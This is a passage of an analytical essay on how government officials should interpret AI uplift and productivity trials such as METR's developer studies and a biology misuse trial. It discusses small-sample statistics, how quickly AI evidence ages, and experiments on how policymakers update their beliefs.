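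The second reason, which pushes the other way, is that trials of AI coding tools seem to differ from one another more than medical trials do. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an experiment in which 95 freelance programmers were given the same standard task, with or without the AI tool GitHub Copilot. According to Becker and colleagues, the task was to write a very basic web server, and the tool cut the time by 56%. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a single complex task and found a cut of about 21%, with a wide interval. The standard deviation of those two results and METR's 19% slowdown is about 0.5 on the log scale. Some of that spread is sampling error, and the tools had also changed between trials. But if τ were 0.5, the chance of an average slowdown would be only about 63%.

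Finally, the calculation assumes that the official started with no idea whether AI helps, when both earlier trials had given her reason to think it does. A simple average of the three effects is about 25% less time with AI. That average is crude, and a basic web server is the sort of task that appears many times in a model's training data. Becker and colleagues criticize the earlier work on those grounds, with some justification. But someone who discards the earlier trials because their tasks were artificial is now asking about real work on mature projects rather than the average across settings. METR's result deserves most of its original weight on that question.

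The borrowed figures can't show whether the right number is 65% or 85%, but they make 99% very hard to defend. Officials seldom need the average over every setting. In July 2025, a ministry maintaining a huge old tax system with staff who had known it for years should have taken METR's result quite seriously, and much more so than a ministry building small new websites.

### Benchmarks with few tasks

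Benchmarks have the same problem when they contain few questions, which is becoming more common as tasks get longer and more specialized. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that these error bars are usually far too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions.

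An extreme case makes the reason clear. If a model solves 10 tasks out of 10, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero:

√(1.0 × 0.0 / 10) = 0

When a model solves 10 tasks out of 10, a method designed for small counts gives an interval from about 69% to 100% for its success rate on similar tasks. Taken literally, the score would mean that the model is certain to solve every one. The difference matters a great deal when the tests measure a dangerous capability or whether a safeguard holds. Bowyer and colleagues recommend easy-to-use methods for small samples and provide free software for the Bayesian ones.

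*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested several versions of the bootstrap on small simulated evaluations. Most produced intervals that missed the true value too often, even with around 50 items. Ordinary significance tests performed better, though they were too conservative with very few items.

Comparing models takes more tasks than people tend to expect. Suppose one model solves 60% of a benchmark's 50 tasks and another solves 70%. If the results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 10 points plus or minus 19, so the second model could still be the worse one. Detecting a true 10-point difference 80% of the time would take about 350 tasks. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task can reduce this number, but a ranking based on one or two dozen tasks is mostly useful for spotting large gaps.

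In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions that the test is supposed to represent. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider uncertainty intervals because the test questions are treated as a sample from that larger set. Using data from 22 models, the researchers found that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the larger set.

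Repeating the same questions averages out a model's inconsistency on each one, but it can't show how the model would do on questions outside the test. Adding questions from the same source may not help much either, since ten bugs from one software project tend to resemble each other. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) therefore covers how to plan an evaluation by the number of sources its problems come from. The same limitation applies to METR's trial, where another thousand tasks from the 16 developers would have narrowed the interval, but the results would still have come from only 16 people.

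## How quickly results age, and in which direction

A bigger sample would have made METR's and Active Site's results more precise, but it wouldn't have kept them up to date. Active Site's participants worked in the laboratory from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Righetti, writing for METR, counted four new frontier models launched while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, when even the newest model in the trial was about six months old.

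Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, checked 40 studies of AI models that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in a study was a median of 281 days old when the study came out, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a successor. The median age was 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, and 395 days for journal articles. Preprints can also be out of date if the testing is old. In three that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old. Iacono picked the studies for variety, not at random, so the figures describe only these 40.

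A result isn't wrong just because the model tested is old, and different claims in the same paper can age at different speeds. A claim that one model beats all others may expire with the next release, while a finding about how people use AI may last for years. In METR's first developer trial, the 19% slowdown depends heavily on the tools of early 2025. The finding that developers overestimated their speedup will probably last longer because it is about people.

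### What changes after a trial

Later changes can affect how well people do with AI, how well they do without it, or both. New models usually improve performance with AI, but a company can also change a model without renaming it, sometimes for the worse. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed, while preparing a cybersecurity study, that the same model had started refusing many more requests. If such a change reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some people in the AI group, the comparison becomes harder to interpret. Readers often can't check for such changes, because only seven of Iacono's 40 studies identified the exact version they tested.

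Better tools around a model also raise uplift. On one programming benchmark, the UK AI Security Institute found that new models with a basic set-up have historically done worse than the previous generation with the best outside software around it. An official who hears that a model hasn't changed should also ask whether the software around it has. In biology, Hong and colleagues point to Biomni Lab, a specialized system released since their trial that makes fewer errors in analyzing DNA sequences and writing protocols.

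Safeguards have the opposite effect, at least for dangerous tasks. For some kinds of malicious request, the UK institute needed 40 times as much expert effort to get around one model's safeguards as it had for a model released six months earlier, though it still found weaknesses in every system it tested. It also estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong safeguards on a closed model may therefore limit misuse for less than a year before attackers can get similar help from an open one.

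Uplift mostly rises as people get better at using AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little from AI today but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Kelly and colleagues warn that short trials can't detect whether people come to depend on AI and lose skills they need when it's taken away. If people do lose those skills, a later trial could find a larger uplift partly because its control group had become worse at working without AI.

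Finally, the tools available to the control arm change. As AI spreads into search engines and office software, a realistic control arm performs better and the measured uplift shrinks, even if people with the newest model can do more than before. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, a rival model, rather than with the internet alone. It found no statistically significant difference and involved no laboratory work.

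This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but a health ministry can't use it to learn how dangerous novices with AI have become. Suppose each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by 3 percentage points over the one before, from 20% to 35% in total. Five small trials, each comparing a new model with its predecessor, would probably all produce null results, and nobody would have measured the 15-point rise. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem.

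### When an old null result is a lower bound

Policymakers can reasonably treat an old trial as a lower bound on current uplift if AI has improved since and no other change has reduced uplift. For a misuse trial, that means the task and control arm are the same, users have at least as much practice, and the model's safeguards are no stronger than those in the trial. Active Site's trial ran without safety classifiers, so the lower bound applies better to someone using an unprotected model than to a customer using the public version of Claude or ChatGPT.

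If the control arm has improved since the trial, the old uplift is no longer a lower bound on current uplift. The trial's success rate for people with AI may still be a lower bound on their current success rate, because it doesn't depend on what the control arm had.

Even when the conditions hold, the lower bound is the bottom of the confidence interval, not the headline estimate. The interval for Active Site's main outcome ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If uplift has only grown since then, an official can conclude that AI now multiplies a beginner's chances by at least 0.24, which isn't useful. The top of the interval is the informative part of a null result. In mid-2025, AI probably didn't multiply beginners' chances by more than about 2.6, but that limit becomes less reliable as models improve.

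Evidence that AI is dangerous tends to stay useful for longer than evidence that it's safe. The UK institute's interval for how much AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible protocol ran from 2.8 to 7.9. If later models are better and the other conditions hold, 7.9 may be out of date, but 2.8 is still a sensible minimum.

The results of trials done on paper roughly fit this pattern. RAND and OpenAI found no significant effect with models from 2023, while the UK institute and Anthropic later found large effects. The tasks, participants and scoring all differed, so the change is only a rough measure of progress. Large effects also haven't appeared in every subject. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a pre-release model helped people with a little scientific training plan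 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks.

### METR's second trial of developers

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to find out whether newer tools had changed its first result. Ten of the original 16 developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task the developers submitted. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

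The estimates had moved toward a speedup, as METR reported in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR doesn't trust the new figures much. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some as well. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore left out tasks that would have shown a very large speedup.

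Other problems are harder to assess. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Some abandoned tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those. If people gave up mainly on the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. The quality of the finished work also differed in some cases, and if the work done with AI was less careful, the speedup would look too big.

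METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but it calls the data only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) attempts a rough estimate. It puts the speedup at 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled these high gainers, the speedup would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favored a large speedup, and nobody can really correct for tasks that developers never submitted. Still, the exercise suggests that selection could hide a speedup several times larger than the measured one.

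The returning developers offer the best comparison between the two trials. On the log scale, their result moved from 0.17 to −0.20, a shift of about 0.37, which is more than four times the first trial's standard error of 0.08. An official who relied on the first trial in early 2026 therefore had more reason to worry about its age than its sample size.

The size of the shift is very uncertain, because the second estimate is noisy too. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.14, so if the two estimates are roughly independent:

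√(0.08² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.16

The shift of 0.37 has a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.7. Taking account only of chance, the newer tools cut the time developers took with AI, relative to their time without it, by somewhere between 5% and 50%. Six of the original developers are missing from the second trial, and if they were the keenest on AI, the real shift was larger.

From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times as valuable for March 2025 and twice as valuable for March 2026, and respondents forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The typical respondent also reported doing tasks three times as fast. METR puts more weight on value than on speed, because people can use AI to quickly do things that weren't worth doing.

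These levels are probably too high. Developers in the first trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the work of only two, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

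The change from year to year may be more reliable than the figure for either year. If people exaggerate by the same factor in both years, dividing one answer by the other cancels the exaggeration, and 2 divided by 1.3 is a rise of about 50% in a year. The exaggeration won't cancel if people misremember how useful AI was a year ago. But the survey and the second trial have different weaknesses, and both indicate that the benefit grew quickly.

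### How long medical evidence lasts

In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 medical reviews, each of which combined the results of several trials of a drug, device or procedure. They looked for signs that a review needed updating, such as a change in whether a main result was statistically significant, a change of at least 50% in the size of the effect, or new information about harm. Half the reviews lasted at least 5.5 years without such a sign, but 23% showed one within two years, and 7% already needed updating on the day they came out.

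By a loose version of this test, METR's first result lasted about seven months. The result, published in July 2025, was a statistically significant slowdown. By February 2026, the estimate for returning developers was a speedup that was not statistically significant.

The comparison is a bit unfair to METR, since the typical medical review combined 13 studies with 2,663 participants. Reviews whose trials had conflicting results also went out of date about twice as fast as the rest. A review can also need an update even if its conclusion still holds. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* found that only 8 of 204 updated reviews from Cochrane, a large producer of medical reviews, changed their conclusion. More than half of the 204 had no new trials to add to the main analysis, so there was often nothing to change the conclusion.

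A more basic difference is that a drug is the same chemical ten years later, so new trials mostly help doctors learn more about a fixed effect. Even a flawless trial of an AI model can go out of date because people have moved on to another model.

Nobody can yet calculate a figure like 5.5 years for AI. That would take many studies repeated on newer models, and only three of the 40 studies in Iacono's sample had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono warns that the "half-lives" in the title are a metaphor, and that a result's age in days isn't enough to determine how much to discount it.

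### Adding age to the updating formula

Under the updating formula, an official moves from her old estimate toward a trial's result by a fraction w, which is smaller when the result is less certain. She can allow for age by changing the two numbers that she takes from the trial. If t is the number of months since the trial collected its data:

aged result = result + trend × t

variance of aged result = (standard error)² + (u × t)²

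The trend is how much she thinks the effect changes each month, and u is how unsure she is of that monthly figure. The first line moves the result to where she now expects it to be. The second makes the result less certain as it ages. To apply the result to a different setting, she should also add the between-study variation.

Suppose it is April 2026, and a ministry wants to know how much AI helps experienced developers who work on large, familiar projects. METR's first trial is about 12 months old, counting from the middle of its data collection. The official thinks the time that tasks take with AI has been falling by about 3% a month relative to the time without it, which is a trend of −0.03 on the log scale, and she sets u at 0.02. Then:

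0.174 − 0.03 × 12 ≈ −0.19

0.08² + (0.02 × 12)² ≈ 0.064

The slowdown of 19% has become an expected speedup of about 17%. Uncertainty about the trend now makes up 90% of the variance.

Before looking at the trial, she had heard from software companies and colleagues that AI now cuts task time by 40%. She gave this a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. Her new estimate depends heavily on how she treats the trial's age:

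| How she treats the trial's age | w | Her new estimate of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.93 | 14% longer |
| Adds the uncertainty but no trend | 0.58 | 10% shorter |
| Adds the trend but no uncertainty | 0.93 | 19% shorter |
| Adds both | 0.58 | 27% shorter |

If she ignored the trial, she would keep her estimate of 40%. So a year-old trial of 16 people should still make her noticeably more skeptical of what she has heard, but it shouldn't persuade her that AI slows developers down.

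The trend and u are assumptions, though the second METR trial provides a weak check on them. They imply that about seven months after the first trial, AI would cut task time by about 4%, with a plausible range from a 30% cut to a 32% increase. The second trial's estimates, an 18% cut for returning developers and a 4% cut for new ones, are both well inside that range.

With these figures, a result's age adds as much uncertainty after four months (0.02 × 4 = 0.08) as the small sample does. Running the first trial with ten times as many developers would have cut its standard error to about 0.025. But a year later, the total uncertainty would have been 0.24 instead of 0.25, so the larger sample would hardly have been worth the money, which would have been better spent on getting results faster.

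Active Site's main outcome is different because its standard error was 0.69. Even if u were 0.05 a month, age would take about 14 months to add as much uncertainty as the sample did. The result was so imprecise that its age mattered less at first. A repeat with the same number of people and equally few successes would be more current but not much more informative.

### Choosing a trend

Choosing the trend is hard because measures of AI progress disagree. The UK institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete was doubling about every eight months. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, cites a 2026 update that puts the doubling time for similar measurements at about four months for recent models. Over a year, task length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

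Even a single benchmark can give two very different rates of progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design AI experiments. Each model proposed experiments on eight research problems while a separate coding agent ran them, and the researchers compared the models with the best human expert on each problem. One measure was how little computing power a model needed to match a given score. On that measure, the best models improved by a factor of two every 14 months before December 2025 and every three months since. The other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of computing power, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

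An official who extended the earlier trend in computing efficiency in December 2025 would have expected a gain of about 1.6 times over the next nine months. At the newer rate, the gain was 8 times. Because trends can break, u should be generous, and it should be larger when the latest models do something their predecessors couldn't. The relevant measure also depends on the decision. If a ministry cares about the quality of the finished work, the slower trend is closer to what it needs.

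These doubling times don't measure how uplift changes over time. AI already outscored most virologists on written questions before Active Site's trial, yet beginners in the trial got little measurable help from it in the laboratory. Only repeating the trial with newer models would measure the trend in uplift directly, and no such repeat appears to be public.

The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected slow progress. After they learned the 2025 result of 5.2%, their median forecast for people with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

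They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the earlier models' mistakes on the DNA task. If better advice raised the number of people who succeeded at that task from 12 to about 25, and a third of them went on to complete all three core tasks, as in 2025, about eight of the 77 (11%) would do so, four years earlier than the forecasters expected. This assumes the extra people would be as good at the other two tasks as the original 12, which is probably optimistic. But it's a good reason to give the 2026 forecast a much wider range than the forecasters did, since half of their estimates fell between 6% and 7.5%.

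## How officials and experts change their minds after a trial

The forecasters who predicted Active Site's result also estimated the chance of a man-made epidemic, once before they learned the result and once after. Their answers, which Parry and colleagues collected for the Forecasting Research Institute, show how specialists reacted to a real AI trial. Other researchers have run similar experiments with government officials, but those were about schools, taxes and savings accounts.

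### What forecasters made of Active Site's result

The survey covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events. The overall forecasts were 27% success with AI and 12% without, but the groups differed widely. The median virologist expected 40% with AI and 30% without, while the median superforecaster expected 16% and 8%. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, so the virologists were furthest off. There were too few virologists to rule out chance, but a ministry that had asked only them would have greatly overestimated what beginners can do.

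The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's result. Thirty kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Whether a fall of one-third was too big depends on how much of the danger comes from beginners who use AI. Suppose that part of the risk is proportional to their success rate. If a forecaster's estimate of the rate drops from 27% to 5.2%, about 81% of that part disappears. For the total risk to fall by a third, beginners with AI must have made up about 40% of it:

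0.33 / 0.81 ≈ 0.41

That is a lot, given that the total includes laboratory accidents and attacks by trained biologists. The forecast was also for 2028, when people will have much better models than those in the trial. But the control group also did worse than expected, so it made sense to worry less about beginners without AI too. The typical revision was in the right direction but probably somewhat too large.

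Forecasters also imagined that a 2026 repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift. Under that assumption, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% when they imagined a 50% success rate.

These answers are hard to reconcile with the first survey, in which the median forecast was 27% for the AI group's success rate but only 0.3% for the outbreak risk. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a jump from 5% to 25% within a year would mean that AI was improving fast. Medians can also mislead, since the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. But many forecasters probably hadn't connected the two questions until the survey required it. Parry and colleagues found only small differences in outbreak forecasts between people who predicted the trial well and those who predicted it badly.

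It would be unwise to read much into the exact size of the drop. The 15 people with the most accurate forecasts had the least to learn from the result, yet their median fell by a larger fraction, from 0.18% to 0.10%. Everyone in the second survey had also seen the other forecasters' answers, and there was no comparison group that hadn't seen the trial. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of the trial from the effect of seeing those answers. Either could also explain why the forecasters' estimates were much closer together the second time.

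### Officials treat weak and strong results too much alike

A better test is to show different people different results at random. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) did this with 378 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers. The workshops helped officials plan evaluations of their own programs, so the participants were probably more interested in evidence than most of their colleagues.

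Participants imagined a program, such as paying poor parents to send their children to school, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They used sliders to assign probabilities to the possible effects on enrollment. Then they saw two invented study results, one of which was 2 percentage points better or worse than they had expected. Some saw the results with narrow confidence intervals, some with wide ones and some with none. They then assigned probabilities again.

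This lets the researchers compare how far each person moved toward the new evidence, which is the w of the updating formula, with how far that person should have moved. For someone whose starting estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, w should be 0.68 for a result with an interval of plus or minus 2 points, but only 0.26 for an interval of plus or minus 5 points. Vivalt and Coville found that people's actual w varied too little with the width of the interval, so they moved too far on noisy results compared with precise ones.

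The researchers simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of the same program. The participant ends up with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2 points for someone who starts with the same beliefs and follows Bayes' rule. The participant is therefore much too sure of the answer, and the gap persists even after nearly 50 studies.

The evidence for this habit is weaker than it looks from those figures. Only one of the three main tests of it was statistically significant. In 45% of cases, people moved their estimates away from the new evidence or past it, which may partly reflect trouble with the sliders. Participants also did respond to precision in another part of the experiment, where they divided money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals gave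 8.4 percentage points less to the cash payments and 5.7 points more to research.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors. Each official guessed how much an early-childhood program would raise children's test scores, and most then learned the result of a real trial, which had between 123 and 4,667 participants. Officials changed their guesses more after large trials than after small ones, but apparently not by as much as Bayes' rule would require. About a quarter didn't change their guesses at all.

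How sure an official is at the start also matters. Government officials in Vivalt and Coville's experiment expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programs. Someone who is overconfident in their starting estimate will give new evidence too little weight, even if they follow the formula perfectly. An official who has spent two years hearing that AI transforms productivity, or that it makes bioweapons easy to build, may be overconfident in the same way.

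### Sample sizes are easier to read but can mislead

Many people seem not to understand confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville gave 877 online workers tokens to spend on study results that could improve their guesses. Someone following Bayes' rule would have paid 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise, whereas the workers were willing to pay 22 and 17. They also paid slightly more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, though both intervals give the same information.

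When the researchers showed sample sizes instead, the workers were willing to pay 26 tokens for the most precise result and 15 for the least, which was an improvement but still far from 40 and 5. A ministry could easily do the same by putting the number of participants beside every result in a briefing. But the experiment tested online workers, and its larger samples were always more precise, which isn't always true of AI trials.

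An official who judged trials by their number of participants would trust Active Site's main result more than that of METR's first developer trial, although METR's was far more precise. For trials where few people succeed, reporting the number of successes in each group would probably be better, perhaps with a sentence on how much two more successes would change the result. No experiment seems to have tested whether officials would understand this better.

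### What would good news be?

Vivalt and Coville's participants also gave more weight to good news. On average, people who saw a better result than they expected moved an extra 17% of the way toward the new evidence, compared with people who saw a worse one. When the researchers left out everyone who had moved away from the evidence or past it, the difference fell to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant.

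In this experiment a higher number was always better, because everybody wants more children in school. A higher number is also better in a trial that measures how much time office software saves. If officials have this bias toward good news, a ministry will tend to trust a report that Copilot saves 26 minutes a day and look for flaws in one that finds no gain.

In a trial of a dangerous capability, a high score is bad news for the public. People who favor results they hope are true would make too much of a null result such as Active Site's, while people who favor results in which something "works" would make too much of a large uplift. The experiment can't distinguish these two habits, which would lead to opposite mistakes in reading a misuse trial. Readers also hope for different results. A company that wants to release a model may be relieved by a null result, while an official who has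 spent years warning about bioweapons may find it awkward.

Nobody appears to have tested which way officials are biased in such cases, and the bias may not be general. Hjort and colleagues found little evidence of it among the Brazilian officials, although their test was not very precise. An official therefore has no good reason to adjust her reading of misuse trials in either direction to correct for it.

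### How officials react to a disappointing trial

*Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (Briscese and List, 2024) tested how officials respond when a trial shows that a popular policy fails. Many US states offer parents a small sum to open a college savings account. In a pilot, Illinois emailed 7,500 residents, offering some $10, $50 or $100 and the rest nothing. Only four opened an account.

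The researchers then surveyed 143 state officials, many of whom run programs like this one. On average, the officials had expected 5% of the people who were offered nothing to open an account. Half of the officials, chosen at random, saw the pilot's results before predicting those of a larger trial with 150,000 people. This group cut its forecasts sharply, and most expected no effect, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute.

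In the larger trial, nobody opened an account without an incentive, one person did for $10, 11 for $50 and nine for $100. The difference between none and 11 is very unlikely to be luck, so the larger sums probably had some effect. But the gain was only about three accounts per 10,000 emails, so officials who expected no effect were right for practical purposes. Like Active Site's result, this one mainly showed how rare success was.

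Officials who saw the pilot's results also wanted, sensibly, to spend less on expanding the program or repeating the same trial and more on testing something different. But they were a little less interested in experiments in general. They rated their interest in joining a research partnership at 60%, compared with 67% for officials who hadn't seen the results, and 4% clicked on links to learn about randomized trials, compared with 11%. Neither difference is quite significant by the usual standard. Briscese and List think officials may lose interest in trials when the results disappoint them, but the officials' wish to fund new trials suggests otherwise.

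If the effect is real, it would be more harmful for AI than for savings accounts, because a null result on an AI model has to be retested as models improve, while one on a savings incentive can settle the matter for years. Officials may also have a selfish reason to avoid further trials. In a parallel survey of 1,200 Americans, learning about the failed pilot reduced people's trust in the competence and integrity of the agency that ran it. A short explanation of why such trials are useful restored much of the lost trust in the agency's competence, but not in its integrity.

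Briscese and List (2026) have since registered a plan for a second experiment, under the same title, that will use a different null result. One group of officials will see only the result, and another will also read why the study is reliable. If the second group stays more interested in trials than the first, officials probably doubted the study rather than trials in general.

### Pooling results and explaining methods

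In *Learning about Cumulative Learning*, Nellis, Dunning and colleagues tested whether several coordinated studies persuade people more than a single study does. They used six trials, in five countries, that tested whether telling voters how their politicians had performed changed how people voted. All six found little or no effect. At an event in Washington, 55 people who work on democracy and governance saw four presentations in random order and tried to predict the result of a trial they hadn't seen. One presentation gave the result of a single trial, and another combined the results of five of them. A third described an older study from Brazil that had found a large effect, and the fourth contained no results.

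The presentation of combined results made a significant difference on four of the six outcomes measured, compared with the presentation without results, while the single trial made a significant difference on none. This doesn't prove that combining trials works better, because in a direct comparison the combined results did significantly better than the single trial on only one outcome, how much money participants would give to voter information. With fewer than 50 people in each comparison, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage.

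The striking study from Brazil is a warning for anyone who briefs officials on AI, because it moved predictions about how people would vote further in the wrong direction than the five combined trials moved them in the right one. By the end, when everyone had seen all the evidence, the share who correctly predicted no effect had risen from 27% to 71% for voting choices and from 44% to 88% for turnout. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, but they suggest that officials can recover from a misleading result if they also see the rest of the evidence.

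These six trials were unusually easy to combine because they addressed the same question, had similar designs, and their results agreed. Trials of AI capability tend to use different tasks, control groups and models, so an average of their results would need far more explanation.

Explaining a study may matter more a few weeks later than on the day officials read it. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked 2,079 US education officials to predict how much a city's charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would improve math scores. Some officials then saw researchers' estimate from earlier experiments, while others saw the same estimate with a short, plain account of the method. Popular charter schools choose their pupils by lottery, so researchers can compare the children who won a place with those who lost.

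Officials initially gave the estimate a weight of about 35%, and their own earlier view the rest, whether or not they had read the explanation. Six weeks later, the estimate's weight had fallen to 20% among those who had read the explanation and to 7% among those who had seen only the number.

For an AI trial, a similar paragraph could describe how researchers assigned people to groups, what the control group was allowed to use, and which model the treatment group had. This remedy takes little effort and probably carries over better than most because it doesn't depend on the trial's subject. But a good account of the method can also make a result stay in officials' minds, and they may still believe it after the model has been replaced. Including the test dates in the same paragraph would be wise, though no one has checked whether officials would remember them.

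### Turning a result into something officials can weigh

Officials also have trouble working out what an effect is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal officials the most they would spend on various hypothetical programs. The programs differed in how many people they reached, how long the benefits lasted and whether they changed the outcome that mattered or only a step toward it. The researchers multiplied these features together to get a single measure of impact.

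When a program's impact rose by 1%, the amount officials would pay rose by only 0.33%, so they would pay about twice as much for a program that did ten times as much good (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). This weak response may partly reflect real preferences, since an official may value having a new program whatever its size. But two simple aids changed the answers, which suggests that much of the weak response came from difficulty with the arithmetic. Showing officials two versions of a program side by side raised the 0.33% by 0.26 percentage points, enough for them to pay almost four times as much for ten times the impact. Giving them a calculator that converted each price into an annual cost per beneficiary raised it by 0.20 points.

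The side-by-side layout would be easy to try with AI trials. A briefing could put a trial with an internet-only control arm next to one whose control arm had last year's chatbot, so that officials notice why the uplifts differ. A calculator would be riskier. If 1,000 untrained people a year attempted a dangerous procedure and 2% succeeded without AI, an AI that doubled their chances would add 20 successes. That is much easier to picture than a risk ratio of 2, but nobody knows how many people would try, so the result would depend mostly on a guess.

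### From a changed mind to a changed policy

Changing officials' beliefs doesn't necessarily change what they do. At the six-week follow-up, Nakajima's officials could recommend priorities to their own education agencies. Those who had read the explanation now had a higher opinion of charter schools, but they didn't rank them significantly higher as a priority.

Hjort and colleagues had more success with Brazilian mayors. They invited a random subset of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about trials in which reminder letters had got more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors hadn't been invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by about 10 percentage points.

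The most likely reason for the difference is that reminder letters cost little and few people oppose them, while educators are divided over charter schools. The mayors also heard about several trials, all with positive results. Stricter safeguards on AI models are expensive for powerful companies, and trial results often conflict, so a new result on AI misuse will probably have an effect more like Nakajima's. A ministry choosing chatbot settings for its own staff is closer to the mayors' position.

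### What is still untested for AI

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports the closest experiment on AI, though it did not involve officials or trials. In it, people revised their estimates of an AI's accuracy as they saw it succeed or fail. They moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

This can be reconciled with Vivalt and Coville's finding that people make too much of noisy studies if people change their views by a similar, moderate amount however strong the evidence is. If officials do this with AI, they will overreact to a single small trial and underreact when several good ones agree.

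The biggest gap in these experiments is that none varied the age of a study, only its size, precision, location or method. Age matters little for research on school meals, but a year can reverse a result about AI. Another part of Nakajima's survey used a method that could test whether officials take age into account. Officials chose between pairs of imaginary studies and favored those with more students, more sites and conditions like those in their own districts. They showed no preference for experiments over studies that merely compared pupils at different schools. Researchers could repeat this exercise with AI trials, adding the test date and the model's name to each description.

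## Whether to act before the trials are in

Officials often have to decide what to do before anyone has run the trial they need. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments set up after a 2023 summit on AI safety, called this choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma."

The speed of AI makes this worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They also give an example of a rule that may already be becoming outdated. Some governments, including California and New York, regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers can now get better results by using more computing power each time a model answers, which a training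 threshold doesn't count.

### Why waiting for proof favors inaction

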